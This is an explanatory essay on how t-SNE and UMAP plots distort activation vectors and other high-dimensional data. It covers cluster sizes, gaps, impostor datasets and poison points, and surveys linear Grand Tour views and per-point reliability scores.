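In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on small artificial datasets whose structure they knew. One dataset had two round clusters in a plane, one ten times as spread out as the other. In the t-SNE plot, the clusters look about the same size. The data had only two dimensions, so the loss of dimensions can't explain the distortion.

The cause is the perplexity search, which gives every point the same effective number of neighbours. Suppose the second cluster is an exact copy of the first with all distances multiplied by 10, and the two are far apart. The search then makes the widths in the second cluster ten times as large. Since

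exp(−(10*d*)² / 2(10*σ*)²) = exp(−*d*² / 2*σ*²),

the affinities within the two clusters are identical. t-SNE arranges the points using only the affinities, so the plot can't show which cluster was larger. The same step magnifies dense regions within a cluster. When Wattenberg and colleagues plotted two parallel lines of points, the lines curved outwards, because the middle of each line has less empty space around it than the ends do.

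UMAP also evens out cluster sizes, because it divides distances by a scale that it fits separately for each point. In a plot of activation vectors, a thousand nearly identical photographs of one wristwatch might therefore cover as much space as a thousand varied photographs of dogs. UMAP still draws a cluster of 1,000 points larger than one of 100 points with the same spread.

### Gaps between clusters

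Another of the artificial datasets has three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At low perplexities, t-SNE draws the clusters about equally far apart. At a perplexity of 50, the plot shows their arrangement well. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities that Wattenberg and colleagues tried showed the arrangement well.

The reason is the Gaussian curve, which has fallen to exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²², at 10 times its width and is lower still at 50 times. Neither value produces noticeable attraction, so the plot barely changes with which of two distant clusters is further away. The exception at a perplexity of 50 fits this explanation, because each point has only 49 others in its own cluster and its curve has to widen until it reaches another cluster. With 199 others in the cluster, a perplexity of 50 or even 100 no longer has this effect.

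Real datasets usually have clusters of different sizes, so there may be no perplexity that suits all of them. UMAP also fails to reproduce the relative distances between the three artificial clusters, whatever the number of neighbours. If a plot places cats closer to dogs than to lorries, that is weak evidence that the layer represents them that way.

### Clusters in random data

t-SNE can show clusters in data that have none. Wattenberg and colleagues applied it to 500 random points drawn from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the plot seems to show dramatic clusters, because each point has strong links to only about two others. These neighbours are close only by chance, but t-SNE pulls them together and pushes everything else away, so the cloud breaks up into clumps.

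At a perplexity of 30, the clumps disappear and the points spread out almost evenly. This is a fair picture, because random points in 100 dimensions are all at similar distances from the centre and from one another. A perplexity of 2 is below the usual range, but someone who tries many settings and keeps the plot with the most visible structure could easily choose a plot like the one it produces. UMAP also shows many small false clusters if the user sets the number of neighbours very low.

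Perplexity also affects which shapes appear. In one example, a tight group of points lies at the centre of a group 50 times as spread out. At a perplexity of 30, t-SNE correctly shows one group inside the other but makes the inner group much too large. At 50, the outer group turns into a ring, because all its points are about equally far from the inner group. A viewer who saw only this plot might think the outer points formed a loop in the original space. UMAP expands the inner group until it overlaps the outer one, so its plot doesn't show the containment at all.

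Some false structure comes from the optimisation. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times on points along a trefoil knot, a knotted closed loop. At a perplexity of 2, two runs produced a circle, and the other three broke the loop in different ways. At a perplexity of 50, all five runs gave the same picture. When they stopped t-SNE too early, after 10 to 120 steps, round clusters looked like lines or even single points.

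### Starting positions

In 2019, Becht and colleagues argued that biologists should prefer UMAP to t-SNE because UMAP better preserves the large-scale arrangement of the data and gives more consistent results. In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, Kobak and Linderman (2021) attributed these differences to the starting positions, which were random for the t-SNE programs in that comparison but came from a spectral layout for UMAP.

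Kobak and Linderman first tested t-SNE and UMAP on 7,000 points around a slightly noisy circle. Starting from random positions, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP a tangled web with several tears. When t-SNE started from a PCA plot and UMAP from its usual spectral layout, both produced a circle. The starting positions matter because gradient descent pulls close neighbours together but responds very little to the overall arrangement. If two parts of the circle end up on the wrong sides of each other, hardly any force pushes them to swap.

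They then repeated the original comparison on its three biological datasets, of 320,000 to 820,000 cells each, using two measures. The first is the correlation between distances in the data and distances in the plot. The second compares the positions of points in a plot of the whole dataset with their positions in plots of random subsets.

| Algorithm and starting positions | Correlation of distances in the three datasets | Reproducibility in the three datasets |
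|---|---|---|
| t-SNE, random | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 |
| UMAP, spectral | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 |

The starting positions matter much more than the choice of algorithm. Kobak and Linderman conclude that there was no evidence that UMAP itself preserves global structure better than t-SNE, and they recommend informative starting positions for both. A reproducible plot can still be inaccurate, because a fixed starting plot can produce the same distortion in every run. On the third dataset, t-SNE with a PCA start put the points in nearly the same places each time (0.92), but the distances in the plot had a correlation of only 0.28 with those in the data.

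### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Some distortions remain however carefully the user chooses the settings. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *T-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that a t-SNE plot can't reveal how strongly the data are clustered. They measure this mainly with the silhouette score. For one point, let *a* be its average distance to the other points in its cluster and *b* its average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

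(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

and the score of the dataset is the average over all points. It is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 for clusters with hardly any separation.

Suppose there are two groups, and the squared distance is 1 between any two points in the same group and 9 between points in different groups. The distances are then 1 and 3, and the silhouette score is (3 − 1)/3, or about 0.67. Adding 99 to every squared distance gives 100 and 108. The distances become 10 and about 10.39, and the score falls to 0.39/10.39, or about 0.04, because points in different groups are now only 4 per cent further apart than points in the same group, instead of three times as far apart.

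The t-SNE plot stays exactly the same. If *C* is the constant, each term in the formula for the affinities changes from exp(−*d*²/2*σ*²) to

exp(−(*d*² + *C*)/2*σ*²) = exp(−*C*/2*σ*²) · exp(−*d*²/2*σ*²).

The first factor is the same for all neighbours of a given point, so it cancels between the numerator and every term of the sum in the denominator. With a width of 1, for example, a point's affinity to a member of its own group is about 55 (e⁴) times its affinity to a member of the other group, both before and after the change. Because the change doesn't alter the affinities at any given width, the perplexity search also gives the same widths as before.

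We can construct a set of points with the new distances by giving each original point an extra coordinate of its own, which is √(*C*/2) for that point and 0 for all the others. Any two points then differ in two of the new coordinates, which together add *C*/2 + *C*/2 = *C* to their squared distance.

Bergam and colleagues combine such shifts with a change of scale to prove that every clustered dataset has an "impostor", a dataset with the same possible t-SNE plots but a silhouette score arbitrarily close to zero. Even a plot with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with almost no separation. They prove the same for two other common measures of clustering. They built an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. The plots of the two datasets are practically indistinguishable, although the clusters in the impostor data are much less distinct.

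Many people run PCA before t-SNE, which breaks the exact symmetry because PCA may discard some of the coordinates that carry the constant. But in tests with 1,000 points from two artificial clusters, datasets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar plots.

The shift doesn't change which neighbours are nearest. In the example, every point is still closer to all members of its own group than to any member of the other. Adding the extra coordinates also leaves the original ones unchanged, so a later layer could separate the two groups as easily as before. The plot therefore doesn't mislead a viewer about whether a layer's activations distinguish two classes, but it can badly mislead them about how much of the difference between activation vectors is due to class.

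Ignoring a constant added to every squared distance can even be an advantage. Random noise spread over many coordinates adds nearly the same amount to each one, so t-SNE largely filters it out. Bergam and colleagues plotted samples from two clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. The relative differences between distances shrank as the number of dimensions grew, but the plots still showed both clusters.

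### Nearly identical data, different plots

The same symmetry also means that two almost identical datasets can produce very different plots. For example, one dataset could have two clear clusters and another of the same size could have a ring. If we shrink both until all their distances are tiny, then add 1 to every squared distance, the plots still show two clusters and a ring. But all the squared distances in both datasets are now very close to 1, so the datasets are almost identical.

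Bergam and colleagues prove that any two plots t-SNE can produce with the same number of points and perplexity can also come from two datasets that are arbitrarily close to each other. To demonstrate this, they took 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the distances by no more than about 1 per cent. Different changes led t-SNE to produce strikingly different plots.

They designed the changes to produce those pictures, and accidental errors of the same size are unlikely to do so. Most such errors would probably give a shapeless blob, judging by the random cloud that Wattenberg and colleagues plotted. But distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, so small systematic differences between vectors can determine the whole plot.

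### One added point

Adding a single point to a dataset can also stop t-SNE from showing real clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters clearly. Then they added one "poison point" at the average of all the others, and the clusters disappeared from the plot. A PCA plot of the same data hardly changed. The effect on t-SNE persisted with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

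This happens because many points in high-dimensional space can all be about equally far apart. The squared distance from each of them to their average is then only about half the squared distance between any two of them, so a point added at the average becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point.

The perplexity search makes this worse. Suppose the 400 points are equally far apart and the perplexity is 30. If a share *s* of each point's affinity goes to the added point and the rest is split equally among the other 399, the definition of perplexity requires *s* to be about 0.55. More than half of each point's attraction is then towards the added point, and the rest is spread too thinly to hold a cluster together. At a perplexity of 1, all of the attraction is towards the added point. For that case, Bergam and colleagues prove that a dataset with a silhouette score of 0.42 and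 one with no clusters can have exactly the same plots once the point is added.

A blank image or a document that mixes many topics could conceivably have an activation vector near the average of the vectors for unrelated inputs. The experiment doesn't show whether this happens with real inputs often enough to matter.

### Outliers

t-SNE is a poor way to find unusual inputs, which may be just what a researcher is looking for. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by the widest empty strip that separates it from all the other points. They divide the strip's width by the largest distance among the other points, or by 1 if that distance is smaller than 1. They prove that for large datasets this number can't be more than about 3.27 in a finished t-SNE plot, however far the point was from the others in the original data. In practice it rarely exceeded 0.2.

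t-SNE limits how far an outlier can sit from the other points in the plot. The way it averages the affinities in the data gives even the most remote point a total affinity of at least 1/(2*n*). In the plot, a point's affinities fall towards zero as it moves away from the others. If it is too far out, its total affinity is lower in the plot than in the data, and the resulting attraction pulls it back in.

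One test used 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA separated most of the fraudulent ones from the rest, but t-SNE mixed them together.

Bergam and colleagues tested how added points affect a plot of 2,225 BBC news articles about business, entertainment, politics, sport and technology. The language model RoBERTa had turned each article into a vector with 1,024 coordinates. The researchers added 220 "poison" points between the topics, each made by averaging ten random articles with the centre of a large cluster. These points halved the silhouette score of the original articles in the plot. Adding 1,100 outliers far from all the topics did not degrade the clusters.

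### Which results also hold for UMAP

The proofs apply only to t-SNE, but Bergam and colleagues repeated the main experiments with UMAP and describe the results as preliminary.

| Test | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor for the blood cells | Practically the same plot | Similar clusters in different positions |
| Small changes to equally distant points | Very different plots | Very different plots |
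| One added point at the average | Clusters disappear, even in larger datasets | Weaker effect |
| Several added points | Large loss of cluster structure | Clusters can change shape considerably |
| Distant outliers | Usually at the edges of clusters | Often deep inside clusters |

The result for the impostor follows from UMAP's formula. UMAP subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour from all of a point's other distances, so a constant added to the plain distances would cancel exactly. The impostor has a constant added to the squared distances instead. If the constant *C* is large, the new distance is approximately

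√*C* + *d*² / (2√*C*).

The first term cancels, and UMAP then rescales what is left, so it compares squared distances instead of plain ones. The neighbours keep their order, but their relative weights change somewhat, which can move the clusters.

### Clusters that t-SNE misses

A plot without clusters doesn't prove that the data have none. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) presents five datasets in which pairs of points with high affinity mostly belong to the same known group. The datasets include sensor readings from a space shuttle, radar measurements of forests and simulated particle collisions, and range from 58,000 to 11 million points. t-SNE drew each dataset as either a single mass or many small fragments.

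On the three smallest datasets, t-SNE failed to show the main groups at perplexities from 10 to 150, using curves with different tails, or with two other optimisation methods. Those methods often reached a lower loss, which should mean a better plot. Another algorithm, stochastic cluster embedding, showed the groups clearly even though its plots had a higher t-SNE loss. The problem is therefore what t-SNE optimises, not how well it does so. The likely reason is that the loss depends mostly on getting each point's few nearest neighbours right, so leaving clear space between groups of many thousands of points does little to lower it.

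All five datasets are larger than the roughly 20,000 points for which the standard settings meet Linderman and Steinerberger's conditions. For larger datasets, Linderman and Steinerberger suggest a much stronger exaggeration. Yang and colleagues do not describe trying this, so it might have helped.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether real data satisfy the assumptions behind the two proofs that t-SNE shows clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger require a minimum affinity between any two points in the same cluster. In a standard test with two crescent-shaped clusters, 92 per cent of these pairs fall below the minimum, because points at opposite ends of a crescent are far apart. The sample of handwritten digits that Linderman and Steinerberger used as an example also fails the condition. Arora and colleagues require a minimum distance between clusters, and every dataset that Yang and colleagues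 checked failed that requirement. The theorems are still correct, but they can rarely guarantee that t-SNE will show the clusters in a user's data. t-SNE often shows clusters even when the conditions don't hold, as it does for the digits.

### Why a flat plot can't keep every neighbourhood

A better algorithm could avoid some of these problems, but not all of them. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) study what any method could achieve. They represent a dataset as a network that links neighbouring points. A plot preserves the network if, for some distance *r*, all neighbours are less than *r* apart and all other pairs are at least *r* apart. The plot may otherwise distort distances by any amount.

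A two-dimensional plot cannot always preserve which points are neighbours. For example, a point may have six neighbours, no two of which are neighbours of each other. The plot would have to place all six less than *r* from the first point and at least *r* from one another. Any two of them would then be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from the first point, so at most five could fit around it. In high-dimensional data, a point can have hundreds of such neighbours. The poison point is an example.

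Snoeck and colleagues prove that almost all networks have this problem. Of all possible networks with *n* points, all but a tiny fraction need at least *n*/15 − 1/4 dimensions of ordinary space, which is over 660 for 10,000 points. The required number of dimensions still grows in proportion to the logarithm of *n* in more exotic spaces, even if the plot may place non-neighbours somewhat closer than neighbours.

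In such a random network, each of the 10,000 points would have about 5,000 neighbours, far more than t-SNE or UMAP uses. But limiting the number of neighbours doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a million points each have 30 neighbours, and the links are otherwise random.

1. In nearly every such network, at most 15 links separate any two points. If neighbours are less than *r* apart on the plot, the whole plot lies within 15*r* of any one point.
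2. One can choose at least 32,258 points of which no two are neighbours, by repeatedly picking a point and crossing out its 30 neighbours (1,000,000/31 ≈ 32,258).
3. These points must be at least *r* apart, so discs of radius *r*/2 around them can't overlap. The discs would all have to fit into a disc of radius 15.5*r*, which has room for at most 31² = 961 of them.

The points therefore don't fit in a plane or in three-dimensional space, which has room for at most 31³ = 29,791 points.

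However, the neighbourhoods of real activation vectors are not random. Two neighbours of the same photograph are often neighbours of each other, and crossing the dataset may take many links. Points along a line or a ring are easy to draw, as are separate groups whose members are all neighbours of each other. "Almost all inputs" refers to all possible neighbour networks, and trained neural networks may well produce some that are easier to draw.

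The definition is also strict, since a single wrong pair counts as a failure. Snoeck and colleagues leave open what share of the neighbourhoods a flat plot could preserve. They found that even for random networks with distinct clusters, the number of dimensions must grow with the number of points if the plot has to leave a clear gap between the distances of neighbours and those of non-neighbours. This is compatible with Arora and colleagues' proof, because a plot can keep whole clusters apart while scrambling the neighbours within them.

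### The dispute over using these plots

The strongest disagreement about these plots comes from single-cell biology, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. Each cell's measurements form a long list of numbers, like an activation vector. As Bergam and colleagues report, Chari and Pachter (2023) presented systematic evidence that t-SNE and UMAP heavily distort such data and often misrepresent neighbourhoods and clusters. They argued that the methods are unreliable even for exploring data, and likened the plots to art. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) defended the plots, mainly because they are useful in practice.

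Others accept the plots for exploration but not as published evidence. In *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers* (2024), the statistician Rafael Irizarry calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploratory analysis, but warns that people who don't understand how it works can easily misinterpret its plots.

In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) review the field and favor careful use of these plots. They think a plot should suggest hypotheses, which researchers must then test by other means. They list discoveries from their own work that began with a plot, including clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts and a common precursor of two cell types. Plots also helped them find wrong labels and duplicated samples.

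De Bodt and colleagues add that clustering algorithms attract less criticism, although they arguably distort data more by reducing each point to a group number. They think plots are criticized more because people take in a picture at once and find it hard to disbelieve. The review is not neutral, because Kobak, who took part in the dispute, and McInnes, one of the inventors of UMAP, co-wrote it. But its position is compatible with the theorems, which limit what a viewer can infer from a plot alone and don't rule out that the plot is useful for a first look.

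Critics measure how much of the original structure a plot loses, while defenders cite discoveries that later checks confirmed. Neither kind of evidence shows how often a plot suggests something false, and a list of successes usually leaves out the leads that turned out to be wrong.

Published work often doesn't follow de Bodt and colleagues' advice to use these plots carefully. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 papers. They describe misuse as increasingly common and attribute it mainly to limited knowledge of the methods. A typical mistake is to judge how clusters are related by the distances between them, which the plots often don't preserve.

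*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business used simple linear projections such as PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. They frequently used all these kinds of plots to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore data, in ways that could lead to bias or spurious interpretations.

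## Linear projections and checks on a plot

A linear projection such as PCA is more predictable than t-SNE or UMAP, but it shows only two of a layer's many directions. The Grand Tour, which Asimov introduced in 1985, shows a long series of projections as an animation. At each moment *t*, a program rotates all the vectors about the origin and plots two coordinates of the result:

position of *x* at time *t* = first two coordinates of *R*ₜ*x*

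The rotation *R*ₜ changes slightly from one frame to the next, so the points move smoothly across the screen. Given enough time, the tour comes close to every possible view.

In *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger used this method to watch small image classifiers during training. They mostly looked at the final layer, which gives a probability for each of ten classes. PCA helps little with this layer because the probabilities vary about equally in many directions when the classes are equally common. The first two components therefore capture hardly more of the variation than the third.

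### Matching changes in the data

Li, Zhao and Scheidegger wanted the size of a visible change in the picture to match the size of the change in the data, a principle they call data-visual correspondence.

In a fixed linear view, if one vector changes, only its own point moves, and never further than the vector did. In t-SNE and UMAP, the position of each point depends on all the others, so a change in one class can rearrange the whole plot. t-SNE also fails to show some changes in the data, since adding a constant to every squared distance leaves its plot unchanged. A single linear view hides any change at right angles to the screen until the tour rotates the view.

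The difference mattered for a classifier of handwritten digits. Its training error levelled off around epochs 14 and 21 (an epoch is one pass through the training images) and then fell again. The network had learned eight of the digits early, but it began to recognise 1s only at epoch 14 and 7s only at epoch 21. In a linear view, the 1s visibly move to their proper place at epoch 14, and the 7s do the same at epoch 21. In the t-SNE and UMAP plots, these changes are hard to notice because all the points move between epochs. In UMAP, for example, a cluster of 1s at the bottom of the plot turns into a tentacle shape. A chart of the error for each digit would also have revealed the changes, but only to someone who had thought of separating the digits.

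A viewer could also easily make the opposite mistake and take differences between plots for continued learning. The network began to stabilise at epoch 30, but t-SNE and UMAP still gave quite different plots for epochs 30, 31 and 32, and kept doing so until training ended at epoch 99.

### Where an undecided prediction lands

The final layer suits linear views because each class has a corner, the point where the network gives that class a probability of 1. Every other prediction appears at the average of the corners, weighted by its probabilities. For example, if a view puts the corner for sandals at (0, 0), sneakers at (6, 0) and ankle boots at (3, 6), a prediction that gives each of the three a probability of 1/3 appears at (3, 2).

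| Sandal | Sneaker | Ankle boot | Position in the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0), the sandal corner |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | (3, 0), halfway along an edge |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | (4.5, 3), halfway along another edge |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | (3, 2), the centre of the triangle |

Points along the edges of the triangle mean the network is uncertain between two classes, and points in the middle mean it is uncertain between all three. In a classifier of clothing pictures, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger found shoes near the centre at epochs 5 and 10. Later the centre emptied, and most of the shoes the network was uncertain about lay between sandals and sneakers or between sneakers and ankle boots. But pullovers, coats and shirts filled the whole triangle. UMAP kept the three kinds of shoe apart but didn't show which kind of confusion was present, and t-SNE separated them incorrectly.

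This comparison somewhat favours the linear method. The researchers knew which classes to look at and adjusted the view by hand, whereas they suggest that t-SNE may have failed because of a poor setting. The triangle can also mislead, because the other seven classes have corners too. If the corner for bags lay at (3, 2), a confidently recognised bag would look as if the network were undecided between the triangle's three classes. To tell the two apart, the viewer can drag the bag corner elsewhere in the interface. A bag would move with it, while an undecided shoe would stay in place.

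The choice of layer also affects what a plot shows. The researchers altered 89 images of the digit 8 until the network classified them as 0. In the final layer, these images moved to the corner for 0, where the real 0s are. Before the network turned its scores into probabilities, the images stayed near the boundary between the two classes and formed a separate plane.

### What a linear view costs

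A linear projection cannot unroll a curved surface. For a rolled-up sheet of paper, the view along the roll shows a spiral but hides the sheet's width, and other views put some layers on top of others. Different data can also look alike in a projection, even without curvature. *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction* (Roy, 2024) used PCA to plot random points from a five-dimensional bell-shaped cloud and from a five-dimensional cube, and both plots looked like bell-shaped clouds. Each plotted coordinate is a weighted sum of the original ones, and sums of independent numbers tend towards a bell curve.

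A tour also takes time to watch, and it becomes less useful as the number of dimensions grows. On average, a random view keeps 2/*d* of the squared distance between two points in *d* dimensions. That is 20 per cent for ten classes, but only 0.4 per cent for the 512 channels of mixed4c. A typical difference between points in mixed4c therefore appears at about a sixteenth of its real length. Two groups that differ in only a few directions will overlap in almost every view, and the viewer may wait a very long time for one that separates them.

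One remedy is a guided tour, which moves between chosen views. Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, chose views using the direction in which the activations for each class vary most. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the directions for cars and trucks were nearly parallel in the earliest layers and nearly perpendicular by layer 18. At layer 30, trucks still tended to have positive values along the car direction, but by layer 46 the values were negative, as if the network had separated two similar classes. Linear views make such comparisons easier because they don't depend on a random starting point and can show new images without moving the old ones.

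But these views require class labels, so they may miss groups that nobody has labelled. When Hoyt and Owen applied t-SNE to a clothing classifier, the bags formed two clusters up to layer 49, and these had merged by the last few layers. One cluster held purses with handles well above the bag, and the other held clutches and satchels. Both were labelled as bags, so training did not require the network to separate them. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger recommend linear methods for questions about geometry, such as which classes a prediction lies between, but accept that t-SNE or UMAP may be better for finding clusters.

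### UMAP in fifteen dimensions

The two approaches can also work together. *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour* (Li and Scheidegger, 2021) reduces each layer to 15 dimensions with UMAP, then displays the result with a Grand Tour. The extra dimensions give UMAP more room to preserve neighbourhoods. In one late block of InceptionV1, UMAP's loss fell as dimensions were added, up to about eight. In the final layer, it was still falling at 19.

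Separate runs of UMAP produce differently oriented results, so the program has to align them before a viewer can compare layers. If *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the positions of the same photograph in two layers, it finds the rotation or reflection *Q* that minimises

Σ |*Qx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|².

This doesn't stretch either arrangement. The viewer can then follow photographs from layer to layer or see two networks side by side.

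Li and Scheidegger used 50,000 photographs from ImageNet and found that InceptionV1 groups human faces together, although few of its classes involve people. Photographs of dogs with people gradually joined those of other dogs in later layers. Fish in people's hands stayed apart from other fish until the second-to-last layer. The tool also showed that, in a pair of middle layers, InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 had similar groups of dogs, food and vehicles, but only InceptionV1 had a distinct cluster of electronics, buildings and clothes.

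That cluster may reflect a real difference between the networks, but it may also be a distortion from UMAP, which the later rotation can't undo. Li and Scheidegger found that, for the layers of four smaller networks, similarity scores from the aligned UMAP results had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with scores from the original activations. This is evidence that the alignment works on a larger scale, but it doesn't show that any particular cluster is real. Running UMAP several times on the same layer would show how often such clusters appear or disappear by chance.

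The tour can also add false structure. A Klein bottle is a closed surface that needs four dimensions to avoid passing through itself. When Li and Scheidegger used UMAP to reduce one to three dimensions, the surface tore. When they kept four dimensions and projected the result into three, the surface stayed whole but appeared to pass through itself, which it doesn't do in four dimensions.

### False and missing neighbours

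Flattening data can lead to two kinds of mistake about neighbours. If someone squashes a hollow ball flat, points from the front and back become false neighbours. If they cut it open instead, some real neighbours end up on opposite sides of the cut. Venna and Kaski, in *Local multidimensional scaling*, measure false neighbours with trustworthiness and missing neighbours with continuity. For *n* points and *k* neighbours per point,

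trustworthiness = 1 − 2 / (*nk*(2*n* − 3*k* − 1)) × Σ (*r*(*i*, *j*) − *k*).

The sum runs over every point *i* and each of its false neighbours *j*, meaning points among its *k* nearest in the plot but not in the data. *r*(*i*, *j*) is the rank of *j* in the data, with 1 for the nearest point to *i*. Continuity reverses the roles:

continuity = 1 − 2 / (*nk*(2*n* − 3*k* − 1)) × Σ (*s*(*i*, *j*) − *k*)

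Here *j* is a missing neighbour and *s*(*i*, *j*) is its rank in the plot.

In an example with 100 photographs and *k* = 3, a photograph of a spaniel has a Labrador, a poodle and a terrier as its nearest neighbours in the activations, but the Labrador, a wolf and a lorry in the plot, so the overlap is one in three. If the wolf ranks 5th in the activations and the lorry 60th, these false neighbours add (5 − 3) + (60 − 3) = 59 to the sum. Three neighbours could add at most 285, so the trustworthiness for this photograph is 1 − 59/285, or about 0.79. If the wolf and the lorry had ranked 4th and 5th, the overlap would be the same but the trustworthiness would be about 0.99. If the poodle and the terrier rank 6th and 10th in the plot, the continuity is 1 − 10/285, or about 0.96.

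*Trustworthiness and metrics in visualizing similarity of gene expression* reports that random neighbours score about 0.5 for trustworthiness, so a score of 0.79 is worse than it sounds. Every method has to trade trustworthiness against continuity. Venna and Kaski often consider trustworthiness more important, because people tend to examine a few points around the one that interests them. Continuity may matter more to someone who wants to know whether two clusters are really one.

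Neither measure is sensitive to cracks in the plot. In *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026) plotted 2,000 random points from a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. PCA reproduced the sheet perfectly, while t-SNE produced patterns that weren't in the data. Trustworthiness was almost the same for both plots, and so was stress, which compares all the distances in the data with those in the plot. Most points in the t-SNE plot still had nearly the right neighbours, although a viewer would notice the false patterns at once.

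Their alternative, the Gap Index, divides the plot into triangles with data points at the corners and no points inside. If a triangle covers a share *a* of the plot's area, and the same three points form a triangle with a share *b* of the total area in the original space, its deformation is

(*a* − *b*) / max(*a*, *b*).

A triangle with 10 per cent of the area in the plot and 2 per cent in the data scores 0.8, so the plot has stretched that gap. The program can colour each triangle by its score to show which gaps to distrust. A score near zero means only that the triangle takes up about the same share of the area in the plot as in the data. Its shape may still be wrong, since triangles of equal area can have very different sides. The score also doesn't prove that the space between the corners is empty in the data, since the plot may have moved points from there elsewhere.

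### Original distances and repeated runs

Trustworthiness and continuity depend only on the order of neighbours, so they can't detect Bergam and colleagues' impostor datasets, which keep that order. To measure how distinct two clusters are, researchers have to compare distances between the original activation vectors.

The calculation has to use the right distances. *Explainable Iterative Data Visualization Refinement via an LLM Agent* (2026), for instance, calculates the silhouette score from positions in the plot. This score measures how well the plot separates known groups, but it would be the same for the impostor and the original. Distances between activation vectors also have limits, because a few neurons with large activations can dominate them even if later layers barely use those neurons.

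Repeating t-SNE or UMAP with other random seeds and settings is a simpler check. It can reveal clumps that appear only at one perplexity and arrangements that depend on the starting positions. Hoyt and Owen warn that the seed can strongly influence where t-SNE puts a well-separated cluster, while the relative positions of overlapping clusters are probably more stable. Repeated runs can't reveal a distortion that they all share, such as the tendency to draw tight and spread-out clusters at the same size. Using the same seed every time makes plots easier to compare, but their agreement is then weaker evidence of stability.

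Expected clusters may be missing from a plot because the affinities already mix the groups, or because the algorithm failed to keep the groups separate when it placed the points in the plane. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) points out that the usual quality measures don't distinguish these two causes. When the groups are known, one can check before plotting how much of each point's affinity goes to its own group. In the five datasets of Yang and colleagues, most pairs with high affinity did belong together, so the failure came from how the algorithm placed the points.

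### Reliability scores for single points

A score averaged over the whole plot may hide a bad region, so several recent methods score each point. They come mostly from single-cell biology but could also be applied to activation vectors. In *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings*, Xia, Lee and Li (2024) make two lists of plot distances for each cell. The first covers the half of all cells that are nearest to it in the plot, ordered by distance in the plot. The second covers the half that are nearest to it in the original data, ordered by distance in the data. The cell's reliability score is the correlation between the two lists.

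They then shuffle each gene's values among the cells, which destroys the real neighbourhoods, and calculate the scores again. A cell is "dubious" if its score is at or below the 5th percentile of the shuffled scores, and "trustworthy" if it is at or above the 95th. The test is lenient, because it would label a cell with random neighbours "dubious" only 5 per cent of the time. The score also covers half the dataset, so it may miss a mistake among a cell's closest neighbours.

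In a plot of 24,985 cells from *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal, 4.77 per cent were dubious at the original perplexity of 40. Xia and colleagues searched for the perplexity with the fewest dubious cells and found 230, where the share was 0.51 per cent. One type of nerve cell had formed two clusters at 40 but formed one at 230, and the gene activity of the two clusters was hardly distinguishable. This is better evidence that the plot improved than the fall in dubious cells, which is not independent evidence because they chose the perplexity to produce it.

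Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, calculate where the algorithm would put a point if its input changed slightly and all the other points stayed still. In one test, they moved an input in a straight line from the centre of one cluster to the centre of an overlapping one. Its point jumped from the first cluster to the second when the input was between 47 and 48 per cent of the way there. The plot did not place halfway inputs between the clusters, so ambiguous inputs looked like clear members of one cluster.

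Their perturbation score is the furthest a point moves when its vector shifts by a fixed amount in any of six directions, namely both ways along the first three principal components. A high score warns that the point's cluster membership may be less certain than it looks. A second measure, the singularity score, is

1 / (smallest eigenvalue of *H*),

where *H* describes how steeply the loss curves around the point. If the loss is nearly flat in some direction, a tiny change in the input can move the point a long way. High scores scattered throughout the plot suggest that the perplexity is too low and has created false clumps.

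Liu and colleagues tested the perturbation score on a network trained on CIFAR-10. They added photographs of textures, which belong to none of the ten classes, and t-SNE placed some of them inside the clusters for deer, trucks and cars. The score distinguished these misplaced images from ordinary cluster members with an average area under the curve of 0.75, meaning that a misplaced texture scored higher than an ordinary member about three quarters of the time, compared with half by chance. The score is useful for deciding which images to inspect, but not reliable enough for removing them automatically.

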